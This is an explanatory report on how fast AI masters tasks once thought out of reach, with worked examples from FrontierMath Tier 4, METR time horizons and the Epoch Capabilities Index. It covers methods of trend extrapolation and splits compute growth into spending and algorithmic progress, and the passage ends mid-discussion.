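# What sets the pace at which AI masters tasks once thought out of reach: competition, money and technical trends

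## What counts as a task once out of reach, and what sets the pace?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do things that specialists, as recently as December 2024, thought were decades away. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text. Developers then train them further on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to work through long chains of reasoning. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the best level available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

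Some people explain the pace by competition. Frontier developers have a great deal of money, and they spend it to get ahead of one another. Others point to technical trends. Computing power, the efficiency of methods and test scores have risen so regularly that forecasters can extrapolate from them. These explanations are different in kind, though they are often presented as rivals. Extrapolation is a way of forecasting, while competition is a cause that helped produce the trends being extrapolated.

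### Two dated facts

For measuring pace, a task counts as once out of reach if there are two dated records of it. The first is an expert's judgement that AI would not manage the task for a long time, or an AI score near zero on a test of it. The second is a later, measured success. The aim is to explain the length of time between the two.

A near-zero score is the weaker kind of starting point, because it shows only what models could not do when they were tested. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of hard mathematics problems on which none of six leading models solved more than 2%. The paper also reports the view of Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, who thought that in the near term only an expert in the field, or a near-expert working with AI and algebra software, could solve such problems. His prediction is dated and on the record,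 though "near term" is vague. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls a general feeling at the time that the problems would be safe from AI for years. His recollection is weaker evidence than a statement made in 2024, because he wrote it after the outcome was known.

It is sometimes unclear whether AI has mastered a task once thought out of reach. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank (the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems) in about 2054. In September 2026, AI systems produced a claimed solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that validation could take several years. Until then, there is no confirmed date on which AI mastered this task.

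### A worked example: FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. It is run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and its hardest part is Tier 4. In May 2025, Epoch AI flew thirty people to Berkeley, including Yang-Hui He, to write Tier 4 problems of the sort that a professional would work on or hand to an advanced postdoc. The project was feasible because each problem must have a single exact answer that nobody can guess, so no one has to read a proof to check a model's answer.

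Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model may reason and run code, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The original set had 50 problems, and scores cover the 48 that were not public. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of some problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades".

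When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved three of its 48 problems (6.3%), and most leading models solved none, according to Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. By October GPT-5 Pro had reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 31% around January 2026 (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro then raised it to 38%. In May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* reported 23 correct answers, or 48%, for a team of cooperating agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the model of that name.

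The last figure, however, comes from a revised version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more. This left 43 problems, 41 of them private, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of those 41.

The repair may account for about half of the jump from 48% to 97.6%. A flawed problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI had already found a fault in its grader for one problem, and regrading showed that five OpenAI model versions had solved it. If, at the extreme, no model could score on any of the 19 faulty problems, then May's 23 right answers came out of about 30 sound problems, or roughly three in four. The rise since launch is still large after the same adjustment, because three right answers out of 30 is only 10%.

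Testing conditions also changed. Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025, and the May system had no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Its underlying model alone scored 19%. More than half of that record therefore came from how the agents were organised and the computing they used on each problem, rather than from a better model.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions. If that access had inflated its models' scores, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for the next record-holder, a gap that is not statistically significant with so few problems. OpenAI reported the 97.6% score itself, but the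 same table lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a competitor's model, so the conclusion that AI can now solve most of Tier 4 does not depend solely on OpenAI's score for its own model.

The Tier 4 problems that AI can solve are narrower than research mathematics, because each has a one-line answer that its author already knew. Yang-Hui He therefore goes too far in concluding that AI can now solve the generic well-defined research problem 90% of the time. Epoch AI has since collected 49 problems to which nobody knew the answer. By He's count, ten had been solved by autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

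### Four events behind one claim

"AI can do this now" may mean that AI has done a task for the first time in a demonstration, does it reliably, does it at an affordable price, or is used for it in ordinary work. These can happen at different times, so a forecast that does not specify one is hard to score.

A task can be solved for the first time by one system in one lucky run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once by some model, while the best single run solved 29%. A first success can also come from an unplanned shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

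A system is reliable if it succeeds again when asked again. GPT-5 Pro took Tier 4 twice and solved six problems each time. Epoch AI counted eight different solved problems across the two runs, so the model solved only four both times. Its score is 17% if one success in two tries is enough, 13% on a single try and 8% if it must succeed twice.

Price is harder to establish, because it depends on whether failed attempts are counted. The blog thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reproduces OpenAI's estimate from August 2026 that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, allowed $300 for each, and required a proof that a computer could check line by line. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. The two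 results are compatible, because OpenAI priced only the search for solutions to problems its model had solved, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list and the budget before any model tried. The fixed list is the better guide for a buyer who does not know in advance which problems a model can solve.

The use of AI in ordinary work grows at its own pace. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may reflect a new habit of disclosure. People can also adopt AI before it is reliable, since a mathematician who can check a suggestion in five minutes can benefit from an assistant that is often wrong. Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, describes using the models fairly often for a variety of things and expects their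 value to differ greatly among mathematicians.

### The basic measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For leading models, it has grown more than fourfold a year since the deep-learning era began around 2010.

R&D compute is a broader measure that covers all the computing used to develop models, including both training runs and the experiments behind them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a final run takes 10^26 FLOP and the experiments before it take three times as many. The R&D compute is then 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a cost estimate based only on the final run would leave out three quarters of the computing.

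Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. Estimates current in early 2025 put the saving at about a factor of three a year. Multiply training compute by the gain from better methods and the product is effective compute:

growth in effective compute = 4 (more operations) × 3 (better methods) = 12 times a year.

This multiplication means that a developer with a flat budget can still gain effective compute as long as methods improve. Whether methods would keep improving without growing budgets is a separate question.

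These quantities measure inputs or how well developers use them, while two others measure what the resulting models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, by convention 50%, measured by how long a skilled human would need. At 80%, the best models reached three hours in April 2026, on Todd's reading of measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, but only differences in scores between models or dates are meaningful.

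### From money to the task

Most talk of an AI race relies on a causal account with four links. Rivalry and expected profit raise spending. Spending buys more chips, researchers and data. These inputs raise the general capability of models. As general capability grows, models master one task after another, including Tier 4. Success then increases both rivalry and expected profit, because a more capable model earns more and gives competitors more to fear.

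Each link can fail separately. Investors may lose interest while companies still compete fiercely. Companies may spend more on a fixed supply of chips and drive up the price. Additional inputs may bring smaller gains. AI may also master a task early, without going through this chain, because somebody targeted it. One reason companies crowded into mathematics in 2025 and 2026, according to Yang-Hui He, is that they want to sell verifiably correct output, which is easiest to demonstrate cleanly in mathematics. The scores fit some unevenness of this kind. Epoch AI puts GPT-6 Astra at 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 despite a lower overall score. The gaps are modest, though. Astra's mathematics and overall scores differ by four points, which is three or four months of progress at the recent rate.

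Top scores in Epoch AI's series have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a forecaster who extrapolates needs little more than that rate. The best model in the series that September, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Adding 14 points a year for two years gives 164.6, close to GPT-6 Astra's score of 166. Epoch AI fitted the slope to these same years, so the match doesn't show foresight, but it does show how the method works. Forecasters extend the trend in past results without considering spending, chips or competitors, so they can be right without knowing why. The method is weak when one of the causes of progress changes. Models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning gained only 6 points a year, and a trend line fitted before September 2024 would have included no reasoning models.

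Skipping the chain can also lead a forecaster who uses both explanations to count competition twice. The 14 points already include the effect of whatever competition added to spending in those two years. Adding to the slope for fierce competition counts that effect again, unless competition is about to become fiercer than it was.

Rivalry is also distinct from funding, which is the money a developer can spend. Rivalry means that a developer's reward depends on staying ahead of others. A state laboratory with a monopoly can have a vast budget and no rivals, and two university groups can race to prove the same theorem on small grants. Rivalry may make a developer spend more of its money, or spend it sooner, but the developer still can't spend more than it has or can borrow.

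Frontier AI developers have both money and strong competitors, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard's team in London began using a multi-year public grant to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. According to Yang-Hui He, news came in September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had completed the job in eleven days, by a somewhat different route. Anthropic has far more money than a grant-funded team and also competes closely with OpenAI, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference.

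## How does trend extrapolation produce a date, and what does it assume?

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks a measure of AI capability, transforms it so that past results lie close to a straight line, fits the line, and extends it until it reaches the level in question. The forecast is the date on which that happens. Two forecasters with the same data can end up a year apart, because they have to choose which results to include and what shape of curve to fit.

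### Turning scores into a straight line

The right transformation depends on the measure. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so forecasters take their logarithm, which turns each doubling into a step of the same size. On that scale, going from 1 hour to 2 is the same size step as going from 8 hours to 16.

Percentage scores cannot pass 100%, so forecasters usually convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, before extending the trend. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 10% one year and 50% the next. A straight line through the raw percentages gives 90% for the third year and an impossible 130% for the fourth. In log-odds, 10% is −2.2 and 50% is 0, so the line continues to +2.2 and +4.4, which convert back to 90% and 98.8%.

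A straight line fitted to the log-odds of scores assumes that a perfect score is possible, which was doubtful for FrontierMath Tier 4 before Epoch AI repaired it. Such a line through the record scores of July 2025 (3 of 48 problems) and May 2026 (23 of 48) gives 72% for September 2026, well below GPT-6 Astra's reported 97.6%. If the forecaster counts only the 30 or so problems that may have been sound, the same method gives 93%. Two scores are too few for a serious forecast, but changing the assumed ceiling from 48 problems to about 30 is enough to raise this one by about 20 percentage points.

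Top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) already rise in roughly a straight line, so they need no transformation. However, the index's points don't correspond to anything outside it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks into one number. A forecaster can extend the line without knowing which tasks a model with the projected score would master.

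### From 16 hours to a working month

Time horizons do have an outside meaning, and METR publishes the best-known series of them. METR gives each model a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are tidier than most real work. It times skilled people on the same tasks or estimates how long they would need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers then fit a curve for each model:

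log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

Suppose that the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when one will reach 167 hours. That is a working month if a year has 2,000 working hours. The number of doublings in between is

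log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.38

and the wait is this number multiplied by the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the fitted data go.

| Data fitted | Doubling time | Wait from 16 hours (50% success) | Wait from 3 hours (80% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 days | 514 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 443 days | 759 days |
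| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days | 1,140 days |

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Counting from that day, the waits at a 50% success rate end in early March 2027, late July 2027 and early March 2028. Changing only the period of data used to fit the trend more than doubles the wait.

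The last column starts from three hours, the best horizon at 80% success in April 2026, and assumes that this horizon doubles as fast as the one at 50% success. METR finds the two trends very similar. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% then delays the forecast date by seven to sixteen months, so a forecast of "month-long tasks" means little without a stated success rate.

The forecast also extends the trend to tasks that take a person 167 hours, over five times as long as any in METR's test set. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. The measurements are uncertain even near the top of that range, because METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and has estimated the rest.

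Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model when METR wrote that note in March 2026, had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding the tasks METR had made public lowered this to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR instead counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. This happened because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

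An error in the starting point has a limited effect on the date. If the true horizon is half the estimate, reaching the target takes one extra doubling, which adds 89 to 197 days depending on the period used to fit the trend. An error in the doubling time adds up, because it applies to every doubling still to come.

Counting doublings also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 26 AI models. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from the models' successes and failures, and compared this with how long the task took people. For tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

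Outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should stay straight for longer tasks. The last doublings will go by quickly if month-long tasks turn out to be little harder for AI than week-long ones, but they will take longer than the table implies if difficulty rises steeply.

### Which stretch of the past to fit

Estimates of the doubling time are shorter when they use more recent data, so time horizons have probably been growing faster since 2024 than before. It is less certain how much faster. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so the projected wait for a time horizon of one working month ranges from 362 to 545 days.

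The date also depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured many of the models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend line now started lower and ended higher, which made it steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the example, this shortens the wait by nearly four months, although AI had not changed.

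In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the window since 2024 contained about eight doublings, so the 89-day doubling time is probably too short by only a few per cent.

The ECI accelerated at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that, in data up to December 2025, the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending the earlier rate from April 2024 to September 2026 would have predicted about 19 points of progress, but the true figure was nearer 35. The ECI combines many benchmarks, so a quirk of METR's task set is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

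Whether to use only the recent data depends on whether the cause of the acceleration will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it won't, and that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. That may or may not be right, but a forecaster needs some argument about causes to choose between the 89-day and the 196-day line.

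### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. The main alternative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on which growth speeds up, then slows, and ends at a ceiling. Well before the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, a sigmoid looks almost the same as an exponential. METR doesn't fit a sigmoid because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

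In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That gap is weak evidence for a slowdown. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, so the sigmoid can fit the same points more closely. METR also fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself and then scored both curves on that measure, where the few most recent models determine nearly all of the score. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they had no later results to test either curve on.

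Later results are strong evidence against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original estimates on either side of the June 2025 inflection were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the ceiling should be a little over three hours. Three months after the last model in the fit, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding public tasks lowers that estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still about twice the ceiling. METR's new task set raised some scores, but not by enough to explain the difference.

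Ge and colleagues also built a second model, with a better argument behind it. They treat capability as a product of two technologies, the base language model and the later training in step-by-step reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base model and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, or S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a simplified version, it can be proved that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points grows roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

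Both of those curves were too low even before they separated. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025, it would have been about four hours in February 2026, a third of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's tasks can't show whether progress has levelled off since July, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. The top ECI score in September 2026 was close to the existing trend and so gives no sign of a plateau, but two months is too short a period to rule one out.

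The argument about staggered S-curves still holds. If past growth came from one new technique after another, extending the line means assuming that more techniques will arrive on time. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and that they still consider exponential growth plausible.

### How fast the error grows

Even if the assumed shape of the trend is right, a forecast needs a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated one from the cost histories of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law's general form is that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year.

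The usual way to fit such a law is to draw a trend line and treat every departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock has a permanent effect. An unusually large fall in cost lowers the expected cost in all later years, and the next forecast should start from the latest observed cost rather than the fitted line.

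Shocks accumulate, so the error grows with distance. For a forecast τ years ahead, with a drift estimated from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the variance of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The term τ²/m comes from having misjudged the drift, a mistake that repeats every year. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well, and it matters only when the record is short.

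When a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, misjudging the drift, or average rate of change, is the larger source of error. This is one reason to be careful with a trend that began in 2024. By January 2026, METR's data since 2024 covered about eight quarterly changes. If time horizons behave like the costs in Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical error is 2.9 times the size of a quarterly shock for a forecast one year ahead, and 6.5 times for a forecast three years ahead.

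The cost of transistors, for example, fell by 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, with shocks of about 0.24. By the formula, a forecast five years ahead, based on five yearly changes, has an expected squared error of 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 times the squared shock size. The typical error in log cost is therefore √20 × 0.24, or about 1.07. The central forecast is a twelvefold fall in cost, with a typical error of a factor of three either way. Dividing 1.07 by the yearly fall of 0.50 converts the error into years, so the forecast date for transistors reaching a given cost is typically off by about two years.

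Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and checking the forecast against what happened. They made more than 6,000 of these forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. After they allowed for shocks in one year carrying over into the next, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. The data included sudden changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

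Farmer and Lafond's sample somewhat favoured technologies that kept improving. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They made this choice using each technology's full cost history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error margins are therefore more trustworthy for a technology that keeps improving than for one whose progress may stop.

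They also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. Across the 53, the yearly shock was about three quarters of the yearly improvement, plus a small constant. Because the shocks grow roughly in proportion to the improvement, a steep trend doesn't give a more precise date than a gentle one.

### A law in time or a law in effort

All these methods put time on the horizontal axis, as if progress came with the calendar. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that progress comes with production instead. Under Wright's law, the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

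cost = c₀ × Z⁻ᵇ

where Z is cumulative production, c₀ is a starting cost and b measures how strongly experience lowers cost. Whether the calendar or experience is doing the work makes a large difference to anyone who expects production to change. It is very hard to tell from past data, though. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, so does Z. The logarithm of cost then falls by b times that growth rate every year, which is a straight line in time, exactly as under Moore's law.

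If a factory's yearly output doubles every two years, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by 20% every two years. A forecaster could attribute that decline to either the passage of time or accumulated experience, but the two explanations give different forecasts if yearly output stops growing. If time drives the decline, costs keep falling by 20% every two years, and after 20 years they are at 11% of their present level. If experience drives it, the next three doublings of cumulative output take 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years, and after 20 years costs are still at 51%.

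Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested the two laws on 62 technologies in *Statistical basis for predicting technological progress* and found that both laws forecast almost equally well. They note that the laws are indistinguishable when production grows exponentially, as it tended to in their data, and credit this point to an earlier researcher, Sahal. A forecaster who expects production to keep growing can therefore use either law, but the result doesn't show what happens if that growth stops.

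Training compute for leading AI models has grown exponentially, so a trend line of capability against time could fit past data as well as one of capability against compute. A forecaster who extends the line in time assumes either that compute will keep growing as it has or that its growth didn't cause the gains in capability.

### Evidence from wartime factories

To separate the two laws, researchers need a case where production did not grow smoothly and where they know that falling costs did not cause the extra production, because cheaper goods normally sell more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found both conditions in American military production during the Second World War. Orders depended far more on battlefield needs than on price, and output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell.

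Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout. On logarithmic scales, labour per car falls in roughly a straight line as the total number of cars built rises.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data: monthly labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and price indices for contracts in branches of the War Department. For each set they estimated

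change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log experience)

where experience is cumulative production. The constant a captures the part of the decline that comes with time regardless of how much of the product anyone makes. If Wright's law were the whole story, a would be zero.

Both time and experience mattered in all three sets. Time accounted for 33% of the average fall in labour per unit, 60% of the fall in product costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices. Lafond and colleagues conclude that the two contributed about equally, and *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

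The split between experience and time is only approximate. Products differed widely in how much experience lowered their costs. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much experience factories had before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the share due to time to as much as 70%. The contract prices are the weakest of the three sets, with only seven series in the main estimate. When they let each series have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error was wide enough to include their original result.

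Extra production lowered costs, so a forecaster who expects effort to level off should not simply extend the past trend. But costs also fell for reasons other than a product's own production, so progress need not slow as sharply as in the invented factory.

Neither share applies directly to AI. The factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models. The share due to time also includes anything that lowered costs across many products at once, such as better machinery or knowledge from other industries, and somebody had to pay for those improvements. Research spending grew very fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for it by product, so some of what they attribute to time may be the result of research.

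## How much of AI progress is bought with money?

Money buys AI progress most directly by paying for training runs. To see how much of the growth in effective compute this explains, it helps to split it into three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first factor is the cost of the training run, the second is compute per dollar, and the third is the gain from better methods. Multiplying the first two gives training compute. Because all three factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the growth is its share of the yearly doublings.

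### Spending's share of the growth

Since 2020, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a dollar bought about 1.43 times as many operations each year. If algorithmic progress adds a factor of three, the total is

3.5 × 1.43 × 3 = 15 times a year

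or, in doublings,

1.81 + 0.51 + 1.58 = 3.9 a year

Higher spending accounted for 1.81 of the 3.9 doublings in effective compute each year, or 46%. If developers had kept their training budgets flat while the other two factors grew as before, effective compute would have risen about 4.3-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

The factor of three is the least certain number here, and a higher one lowers the share that comes from spending.

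| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Spending | Cheaper computing | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| 20× | 100× | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The other inputs are also uncertain, but they matter less. Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth in training compute is four- to sixfold. If costs still grow 3.5-fold a year, spending's share in the first row ranges from 43% to 50%.

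An older Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models calculated the chip and energy costs of each training run and found that they rose only 2.4-fold a year. Combined with the roughly fourfold annual growth in training compute since 2010, this attributes 35% of AI progress to spending and 21% to cheaper computing. The newer figure fits recent company budgets better. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals include computing used to serve customers, so they are only a rough check on training costs.

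### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much capability has risen, subtract what the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that capital and labour don't account for. The remainder also includes anything else that improved over the same years, such as the training data, which is why Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, considers the name "algorithmic progress" misleading.

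The factor of three has its main support in work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N (the values that training adjusts) and the amount of training text D. They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more as the years went by:

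effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improved. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding a and b gives the rate of algorithmic progress. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly factors of 6.3 to 1.8.

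If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Compute then accounts for 58% of the doublings, close to the 59% in the table's first row for spending and cheaper computing combined. But no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

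A newer estimate doubles the factor to six. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to score models, and related each score to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is what a model gains from more compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama, since models in a family share methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that rise through compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

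The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and progress of about fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

Estimates well above sixfold a year tend to measure how quickly developers catch up with a level of capability already reached. One by Aaron Scher (2025), which Epoch AI includes in its survey of the literature, has a median of 16-fold a year and an overall best guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. It tracks how little compute later models need to reach a fixed level of capability. Because there are few models at each level, a single pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which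 implies a 244-million-fold improvement a year.

Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't help a developer get beyond the best existing model, so the rate of catching up doesn't measure growth at the frontier.

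Anson Ho, who led both studies above and wrote Epoch AI's survey, puts his best guess at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Spending's share of progress falls from 54% at the low end of that interval to 23% at the high end. His best guess and the two published central estimates put that share between about a third and a half.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

That range assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by letting the saving depend on the compute budget, C. If a new method needs only C ÷ f(C) to match what an old method achieves with C, its gain is f(C). If the method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget, f is constant.

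They first removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time. Most of the improvements had saved less than a factor of two. Because their gains overlapped, the measured combined saving was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributed to better methods.

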